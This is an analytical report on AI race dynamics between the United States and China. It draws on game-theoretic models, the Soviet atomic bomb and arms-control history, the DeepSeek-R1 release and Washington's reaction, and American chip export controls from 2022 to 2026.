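*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice, in which each state either pauses work on superintelligence or races with a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on the paper's own reading of surveys of researchers. Near parity, both states race unless they think losing control of the technology would be extremely harmful. With a wider gap, in some cases the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and still expects to win, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The paper also supports the calming argument, since a mutual pause is easier to sustain when there is less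 to gain from winning. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### The case for a wide lead

If a narrow gap makes both sides careless, the leader might do better to widen it. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It agrees with Graylin that there is no finish line, but concludes from this that democracies should try to stay ahead indefinitely.

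Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and disrupted large-scale distillation, and China doesn't match that year's American advances until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their computer systems and set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster than its rivals and so gains an economic and military advantage.

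Much of the safety argument resembles the race models. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies will release models sooner and with less testing, and governments will delay regulation for fear of falling behind. It adds that the follower may be less careful than the leader. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. Anthropic also thinks Beijing will be more willing to cooperate on safety if the American lead is large.

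Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The policies it recommends would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips, stop them from training on its models' outputs, and promote American AI abroad. Its argument could still be correct, but it depends on the leader using the extra time for caution. Qian could not find anyone in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, which is a reason to doubt that the leader would use the time that way.

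The other doubt is how Beijing would respond to a wide American lead. Anthropic calls an overwhelming American advantage a deterrent to aggression, and expects the lead to keep growing. For the Chinese government, that would be a large, likely and durable shift in power, which is what Bas and Coe associate with war. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard waits until it has caught up to use a risky technology, if it is weak or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Stafford and others, a wider gap reduced the risk when enmity was low and increased it when enmity was high. A wide lead is therefore least reassuring in a very hostile rivalry, which is the kind Anthropic describes.

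Graylin argues that denying technology to China provokes the effort it is meant to prevent. He says American controls have sped up Chinese chip development, although the chips remain one or two generations behind, and that the United States will lose leverage as China depends on it less. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers still can't compete.

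Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers a more specific version of Graylin's warning, that too large an American lead could move domestic chipmaking from perhaps fifth among China's national priorities to first. The post argues that this doesn't justify selling chips to China, because China would use them and keep developing its own.

However, its description of Chinese strategy gives the warning some support. In this account, which rests mostly on personal conversations, China accepts being one or two years behind in models because it expects to win by using AI more widely in factories, drones and weapons. The gap doesn't worry its leaders much because they mostly don't believe in superintelligence. If so, Beijing would tolerate a lead of 12 to 24 months only while it seemed unimportant, which would clearly not be the case in Anthropic's first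 scenario.

### What the outcome depends on

A small lead can be decisive in two senses. It can make the leader nearly certain to reach some capability first, and reaching it first can bring lasting power. The calming argument is mostly an argument against the second, while Emery-Xu and colleagues examine the first. In their model, a state's chance of winning the race is σ(mL), where L is its lead in performance after subtracting performance lost to precautions, m is the decisiveness of the race, and σ is the logistic function that CAISI uses to score models. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, luck matters more than a small lead, so a state gains little by cutting corners, and even close rivals can be careful without much reducing their chances of winning.

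According to the paper, decisiveness is hard to quantify but is likely to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one in well-understood ways. That description fits AI well if progress comes mainly from applying more compute to known methods, but less well if it depends on unpredictable discoveries.

How much rivals can see of each other's progress also matters, though seeing more doesn't always help. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and co-authors qualify this, because states that can see each other's capabilities may learn they are far apart and compete less, or learn they are close and cut their precautions. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

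The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the United States a gap that was real and narrow, and that also started a race. A few chosen cases can't test the model, but the missile race shows how a leading state can build up its arms because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead.

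Each rival also needs to see when the other stops. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equal competitors notice at once if the other halts, and neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. If they find out slowly enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because stopping first gains a competitor nothing until its rival notices. Trust matters as well, because if each side thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, since each side is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

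The speed at which the gap closes determines how long governments have to adjust. Powell's argument concerns shifts in power that are both large and rapid. If the follower gains a month on the leader each year, the two governments can renegotiate as they go, and the leader loses little by waiting another year. But the leader could lose its whole lead in a day if the follower steals a finished model.

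Expectations about when a rival will catch up may matter more than the size of the gap. In a later model by Bas and Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, a strong state has imperfect intelligence about a rival's weapons programme. Its estimate of when the rival will finish predicts preventive war better than whether the rival is arming. The nearest equivalent for AI is a forecast of when China will match a given American model. One such forecast, by scaling01 for Mythos Preview, had a 90% band nearly six months wide.

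## The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1972

The United States has misjudged a rival's catch-up time before. On 24 August 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, a little over four years after the United States had tested its own. It had caught up through published research, spies, foreign scientists and a huge programme of its own. The two governments signed their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons in 1963 but did not limit their missiles until 1972.

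### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear fission before the American project began. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, says that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material. They relied on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who later recalled wondering whether to publish it.

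The American government published far more. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official history that revealed which methods of producing bomb material had worked. In a later edition, the Americans cut a sentence about a fault that had nearly stopped their large reactors. Soviet translators evidently compared the editions, because the sentence appears in the Russian version.

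Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Moscow a description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied its design. He also told Moscow about a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have found themselves, because they had no samples to test. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that another spy in the American project, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years.

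The Soviet Union also took about 200 Germans to work on uranium enrichment and related problems. One group, under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl, produced uranium metal for the reactors. Soviet scientists searching Germany found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Most of the effort was domestic. In May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium.

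Most estimates say that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, says the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave that range for Fuchs alone. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the Soviet test, also says a year or two, and cites Holloway's book. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises the same book more loosely, as "months or even years". If one to two years is right, the Soviet lag would have been five or six years without spying, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third. These estimates are judgments that can't be tested, but Holloway agrees that Soviet physicists would have succeeded without the intelligence, only more slowly.

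Stolen designs could not save the Soviet Union more time because it still had to make the plutonium. Kurchatov first scheduled the bomb for 1947, but his engineers had to shut down their first production reactor for a year. A state that steals AI weights, by contrast, needs only chips to run them.

### Why American forecasts were wrong

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts made by the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates.

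| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts' estimates became less accurate as they became more precise. Their final estimate implied that the Soviet Union would get the bomb eight years after the United States, but it took four. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the same office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

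The main reason was misplaced confidence in an American attempt to monopolise uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the known foreign sources of high-grade ore and restricted exports of related equipment. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little uranium of its own, but it found large deposits in its zone of Germany and learned to use ore containing as little as 1 or 2% uranium.

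The analysts had evidence that they were wrong. In early 1947, an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for perhaps 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support production on that scale, and kept their forecast.

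They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project. This left out what the Soviet Union gained from the Smyth Report, its spies and its German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. Anyone who forecasts Chinese AI progress from the number of chips China is thought to have could repeat both errors.

### The American response

According to Burr, Soviet leaders kept their test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up. But an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

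On 31 January 1950, Truman responded to Soviet catch-up by deciding to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Soviet physicists had recommended building one the previous summer, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, had not acted on their advice. Truman's announcement directly sped up the Soviet programme. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within about four weeks.

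How quickly the Soviet Union caught up again depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who put the Soviet test of August 1953 nine months after the first American one. But the Soviet device yielded about 400 kilotons, against 10 megatons for the American one, and its design could not be scaled up indefinitely. The Soviet Union first tested a design equivalent to the American one in November 1955, three years after the American test. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists worked out that design themselves.

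Truman also ordered a review of American strategy, which led to *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper of April 1950 written mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department. *NSC 68* predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union could seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. It warned that two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war", because striking first would bring such an advantage. The forecast overestimated the Soviet program, which the CIA had earlier underestimated. The Soviet Union had only a handful of usable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

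Nitze's group also considered preventive war, which NSC 68 says some Americans favoured. On Powell's theory, the United States had a motive, since it was about to lose a large advantage. The group rejected it because atomic bombing alone probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet troops could still occupy Western Europe. They also thought a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and would make a stable peace harder to build. They recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength instead.

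The United States did build up its military, but the Soviet bomb was only one cause. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, NSC-68 seemed headed for obscurity until events overseas changed that. The most important was North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950. Military budget requests rose from under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to over $60 billion in 1951, according to the Teaching American History edition of Nitze's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (1950). The bomb may also have contributed to the invasion, since Burr argues that it made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's plan.

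The rivalry stayed tense for more than a decade after the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The United States had over 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960, and Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many for most of the 1950s. The Soviet Union matched the basic American capability in four years but took about two decades to match American nuclear forces. An AI follower could likewise match the leader's best model but have far fewer chips to run it on.

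### The test ban and the missile agreements

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two superpowers came close to war. Ten months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests, which continued, and did not require any country to give up weapons.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two further agreements in May 1972, nearly 23 years after the first Soviet test. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted each country's defences against incoming missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each.

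The timing suggests that the Cuban crisis helped produce the test ban, although the two sides had been discussing one since the 1950s. Fear of nuclear war had not been enough by itself. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled losing sleep after his first briefing on nuclear weapons in 1953, and in 1959 he told his generals that even victory could be catastrophic. He still made nuclear threats over Berlin and sent the missiles to Cuba. During the crisis, he and President Kennedy each appealed to the other's understanding of what a war would mean, which Holloway thinks helped restrain them.

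But the crisis also made the arms race worse. Soviet leaders decided afterwards that they had to match American numbers, and built missiles rapidly for the next decade. Holloway says they were motivated more by status than by military need, because they believed the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals.

Parity helps to explain the 1972 freeze but not the 1963 test ban, because the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963. In 1950, Nitze and his colleagues had objected that abolishing atomic weapons would require the United States to give up a much larger stockpile than the Soviet Union would. By 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based long-range missile launchers to the United States' 1,054. But the United States had more bombers and more warheads on its missiles, so neither country had to give up a clear overall lead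 to accept a freeze.

Forces that could survive a first strike probably mattered more, because they removed the danger that NSC 68 had described. Once both countries had missiles in submarines and reinforced underground silos, neither could expect to destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Extra missiles then added little safety. The ABM Treaty preserved this arrangement by leaving both countries open to retaliation.

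In 1950, verification had been the main obstacle to a ban on atomic weapons. Nitze's group thought a ban would need inspectors with unlimited access to the Soviet Union, which Moscow would never allow. The later treaties avoided this problem by restricting only what each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter debris that can be detected abroad, as the weather plane had shown in 1949, and by 1972 satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards. The agreements left out underground tests, which were harder to identify, and the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both arsenals kept growing in ways the agreements allowed, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

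All these changes came within about a decade, so we can't tell from one case how much each contributed. The most plausible account is that the Cuban crisis made the test ban urgent and remote detection made it enforceable. The 1972 agreements required three further changes: survivable forces, which made a freeze safe; parity, which made its terms acceptable; and satellites, which let each side check the other's compliance.

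### Which of these conditions could hold for AI

Survivable forces depend most on physical weapons. A hidden submarine can destroy cities even if the enemy has a larger and better fleet. A state can keep copies of an AI model in many places, but a copy that survives an attack doesn't ensure that the state can punish the attacker. Existing nuclear weapons still protect a state that falls behind in AI, unless AI helps its rival find its submarines or disable the systems that control them.

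Parity could also be harder to maintain in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once each side could destroy the other, a thousand extra warheads changed very little. Nobody knows of a similar point beyond which a better AI model stops being useful, so a follower would have to keep improving its models to remain level.

Some of this verification could carry over to AI. Large data centres are visible from space and use a lot of electricity, so a treaty could count them much as SALT counted silos. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, and a developer that finishes a new model in secret leaves no radioactive debris to reveal it. Nitze and his colleagues faced a similar problem with bomb material. They reasoned that the Soviet Union could hide more of it as its total stock grew, so an early agreement would be safer than a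 late one. Gan's model implies the same for compute that accumulates during a pause.

An AI disaster could give both governments a shared fright, even without a physical weapon. But the Cuban crisis was unusually clear, because both leaders feared the same war at the same time and each knew that the other did. After an AI accident, the two governments might disagree about the cause, or one might see a chance to overtake the other while its rival stopped to investigate.

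Negotiators in 1972 also had the advantage of limiting missiles that would stay in service for many years. Chinese AI models are six to eight months behind the frontier, so a limit defined by the abilities of the leader's best model could be out of date before both governments ratified it.

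## DeepSeek-R1 and Washington's reaction in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. American shares fell sharply a week later. Over the next four months, politicians and companies cited R1 as a reason for tighter chip controls, lighter regulation and more spending. Many of them had wanted these things before R1, so its effect is hard to isolate.

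### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had published in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so it costs much less to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek claimed results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

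R1 added the ability to reason at length. OpenAI had shown with o1, first released in September 2024, that a model solves many more hard problems if it learns to work through them before answering. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version of the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were correct. DeepSeek scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn one point, wrong answers earn none, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

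This raised the early version's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. That version's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added written examples of clear reasoning to R1's training. DeepSeek's comparison with o1 shows where R1 had caught up.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
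| Codeforces | Programming contests (percentile among human entrants) | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on mathematics and contest programming but was clearly behind on factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from China. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its training data might contain reworded questions from older tests.

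R1 mostly did well in outside tests. By 24 January, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model on one version of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that R1 came close to human performance on a task that involved combining elements to discover new ones, but did worse than o1, partly because it tried more new combinations that failed.

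DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December version of o1, so on the tests where R1 matched it, DeepSeek was about five weeks behind. R1 had caught up with the best reasoning model available to the public, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December.

### What the $5.6 million figure covers

Much of the alarm came from a claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 for $5.6 million, which was actually the estimated cost of training V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in just under two months, using 2.788 million chip-hours. It calculated the cost as $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

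The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's size and training data that it should have needed about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek had therefore trained an efficient model that still followed the usual relationship between a model's size and the compute needed to train it.

DeepSeek warned in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the final run. At $2 per chip per hour, running the same 2,048 chips for a year would cost about $36 million.

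Trial runs can use a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes how the institute chose one setting for one stage of post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. It tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 chip-hours in total. DeepSeek's figure includes only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training.

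In a later version of its paper, DeepSeek put R1's own cost at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. That covers only the training added to V3. Together, the two cost about $5.9 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputed the wider comparison in his January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so a model three or four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due around then. He thought V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei runs a competitor, but nothing in DeepSeek's accounts contradicts him.

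### The first ten days

On 27 January, the sell-off wiped $1 trillion off American stocks, according to Nolan (2025). Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in value for any company. Investors feared that if good models were this cheap to train, AI companies would buy fewer chips.

DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, and shares had not collapsed then. Attention grew in late January, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Investors reacted to people's new beliefs about the gap, much as security dilemma theory predicts governments would.

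Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami that evening. The Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents' *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025) records him calling DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries". He also repeatedly called cheaper AI a positive, because American companies could use the method too and get the same result for less money. He added that nobody really knew whether the claims were true. He was calm about the cost of AI but did not accept parity with China, and he promised that the United States would dominate the future. House Speaker Mike Johnson attacked China over AI the same day, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

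Howard Lutnick, the nominee to run the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, was more hostile at his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and found ways around the rules. He told senators that China should compete if it wished, "but stop using our tools to compete with us". He also blamed Meta's open models for helping DeepSeek, according to ThePrint, and compared export controls without tariffs to a game of whack-a-mole, according to Channels TV (2025). At the same hearing, Senator John Curtis called DeepSeek's model "TikTok on steroids", according to his office.

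Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American export controls and could legally sell it to China until the government tightened them in October 2023, so DeepSeek's use of H800s does not support Lutnick's charge of evasion. DeepSeek may also have had banned chips.

### Restrictions and proposals

Government agencies acted faster than Congress. In January, the Navy told its staff not to use DeepSeek, and NASA soon blocked it. By mid-February, Texas, New York and Virginia had banned it from state government devices.

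Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January to ban trade in AI technology with China and joint AI research with Chinese organisations. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May, would have required a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. None of these bills had become law by the end of May.

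Hawley, a Republican, also wrote to Lutnick on 3 February with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Warren and Hawley (2025) called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed Nvidia and other chipmakers for lobbying that they said had delayed the ban on the H800 by more than a year. They asked Lutnick to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January to limit chip exports worldwide. They also asked him to restrict the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip still on sale in China, act against smuggling, and blacklist the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT.

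American AI companies made similar arguments. In his January essay, Amodei argued that cheaper training made chip controls more important, because companies would spend the savings on more capable models. In March, responding to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan, Anthropic recommended tighter controls, including on the H20. OpenAI wrote in its response that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state.

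In April, the House Select Committee on China published a report accusing DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company, censoring answers to suit the Communist Party, stealing from American AI companies and using restricted Nvidia chips. The committee restated these main findings in a later letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

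### The calm readings

Several people in the industry thought the alarm was excessive. In Asia Financial's account of the dispute over whether DeepSeek had distilled American models, Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks compared learning from rivals to carmakers taking apart each other's engines. In the same article, Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor described DeepSeek's contribution as some good ideas for making models more efficient. He thought useful AI still needed many more breakthroughs and much more investment.

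Users had good reason to welcome R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek also released the model's weights under a licence that let anyone use and modify them, and it released smaller versions that needed less computing power. Within ten days of the release, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was offering R1 to its cloud customers. An American company could therefore run the model on American computers without sending data to China.

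Trump was right that American companies could copy the method, but they didn't spend less as a result. Microsoft and Meta defended their investment plans that same week, and Nvidia's shares reached a new high in June. Amodei's prediction that companies would put the savings into better models was more accurate. Observers who reacted calmly had a stronger case about the balance between the countries, since Chinese models were still six to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026.

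The table classes the main responses as calm if they accepted a closer rival, expected lower spending or favoured talks, and as alarmed if they called for restrictions, more spending or a more intense race.

| Response | Date in 2025 | Reading | Binding by the end of May? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market fall | 27 January | Calm: investors expected less spending | No |
| Trump's remarks | 27 January | Mixed | No |
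| Microsoft's offer of R1 | 29 January | Calm | No |
| Lutnick's testimony | 29 January | Alarmed | No |
| Bans on government devices | From January | Alarmed | Yes |
| Bills in Congress | January to May | Alarmed | No |
| Warren and Hawley's letter | 3 February | Alarmed | No |
| Amodei's essay and the companies' submissions | January to March | Alarmed | No |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April | Alarmed | Yes |
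| House Select Committee report | April | Alarmed | No |

Seven of the ten reactions showed alarm, and two of those seven were binding. The stock-market fall is hard to classify, because investors panicked over the prospect of a cheaper AI race. None of the ten was a proposal for talks with Beijing, and no one in the administration suggested that the United States could safely slow down because China would catch up anyway.

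### How much of this R1 caused

Some of the measures people linked to R1 can't have been a response to it. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, as he had promised during his campaign. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, a day after R1's release, too soon to have been a response. The AI Diffusion Rule was already a week old, and the first broad chip controls dated from 2022.

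Specialists were also discussing the narrowing gap before R1. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview recorded at the end of 2024, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said Chinese models had moved slightly closer to American ones that year. He warned against concluding from DeepSeek's earlier models that chip controls had failed. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 older Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, and he expected the controls to matter more once frontier models needed far more chips than that.

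Companies had their own reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging the president to win "the AI War".

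OpenAI's March submission followed the same pattern. According to Transformer, it mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the rivalry in every policy proposal, including those to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules for training data. OpenAI would have benefited from both even without R1. Transformer is not neutral either. The article's author co-wrote a paper criticising the race narrative, and the publication's main funder also financed research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

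But corporate interest does not explain the direction of policy, because the companies wanted different things. Anthropic wanted fewer chips to reach China, while Nvidia wanted to keep selling them. Sacks agreed with Nvidia that the United States would win by getting the world to use American technology. All of them could use R1 to support their positions. Anthropic saw it as evidence of what China could do with American chips, and Sacks saw it as evidence that regulation was holding American companies back. If Warren and Hawley are right about the H800, lobbying also helped China catch up.

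Governments would not have banned DeepSeek from their devices if R1 had not made its app suddenly popular, but the bans were mainly about where users' data went. A much weaker Chinese chatbot with as many American users could have prompted them too, since TikTok had already prompted similar bans without a frontier model.

The H20 restriction is the only binding measure that might have been a response to the capability gap. Warren and Hawley had specifically asked for it because of R1, so R1 probably strengthened the case for it. The government told Nvidia about the new licence requirement a week before the committee's report came out, so the report did not cause the restriction. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

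In May, the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which Warren and Hawley had wanted it to strengthen. The rule was the government's broadest chip control, so withdrawing it at that point suggests that fear of a closing gap was not driving chip policy.

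## American chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It kept tightening the controls until April 2025, loosened them three times by the end of that year, and tightened them again in November 2026. Chinese developers released strong models throughout, so their narrowing gap with American developers can't alone explain why the United States tightened the controls at some times and loosened them at others.

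The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes most of the rules. A company must get a licence from BIS before exporting a listed chip to a listed country. The bureau can tighten the controls by listing more chips or countries, or by judging applications more strictly. It refuses almost all applications under a presumption of denial, while an applicant has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review.

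### Ten changes in four years

The last column of the table gives the most notable Chinese advance of the preceding months, whether or not it influenced the decision.

| Date | Change | Direction | Official reason | Chinese advance shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter | Military use and surveillance | A 7-nanometre chip from the chipmaker SMIC |
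| October 2023 | New limits that covered the H800, and licences for more countries | Tighter | Closing loopholes | Huawei's phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Slowing China's production of advanced chips | A preview of DeepSeek-R1 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Tighter | Preventing evasion while supplying trusted countries | DeepSeek-V3 |
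| January 2025 | Stricter customer checks by chip factories | Tighter | National security and easier compliance | DeepSeek-V3 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer | DeepSeek-R1 |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Burden on American companies | DeepSeek-R1 |
| July 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales | Looser | Keeping Chinese developers reliant on American technology | Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
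| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, with terms set in January 2026 | Looser | American jobs and tax revenue | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad, and formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter | Preventing evasion through rented computing | Moonshot's Kimi K3 |

Several early changes closed gaps that companies had found in the previous rule. The 2022 controls covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's H800 complied because it calculated as fast as the company's best chip but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and began judging chips mainly by calculating power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H800's calculating power.

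The December 2024 rule extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to receive data quickly enough. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes this extension as another attempt to prevent loopholes. The extension also made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

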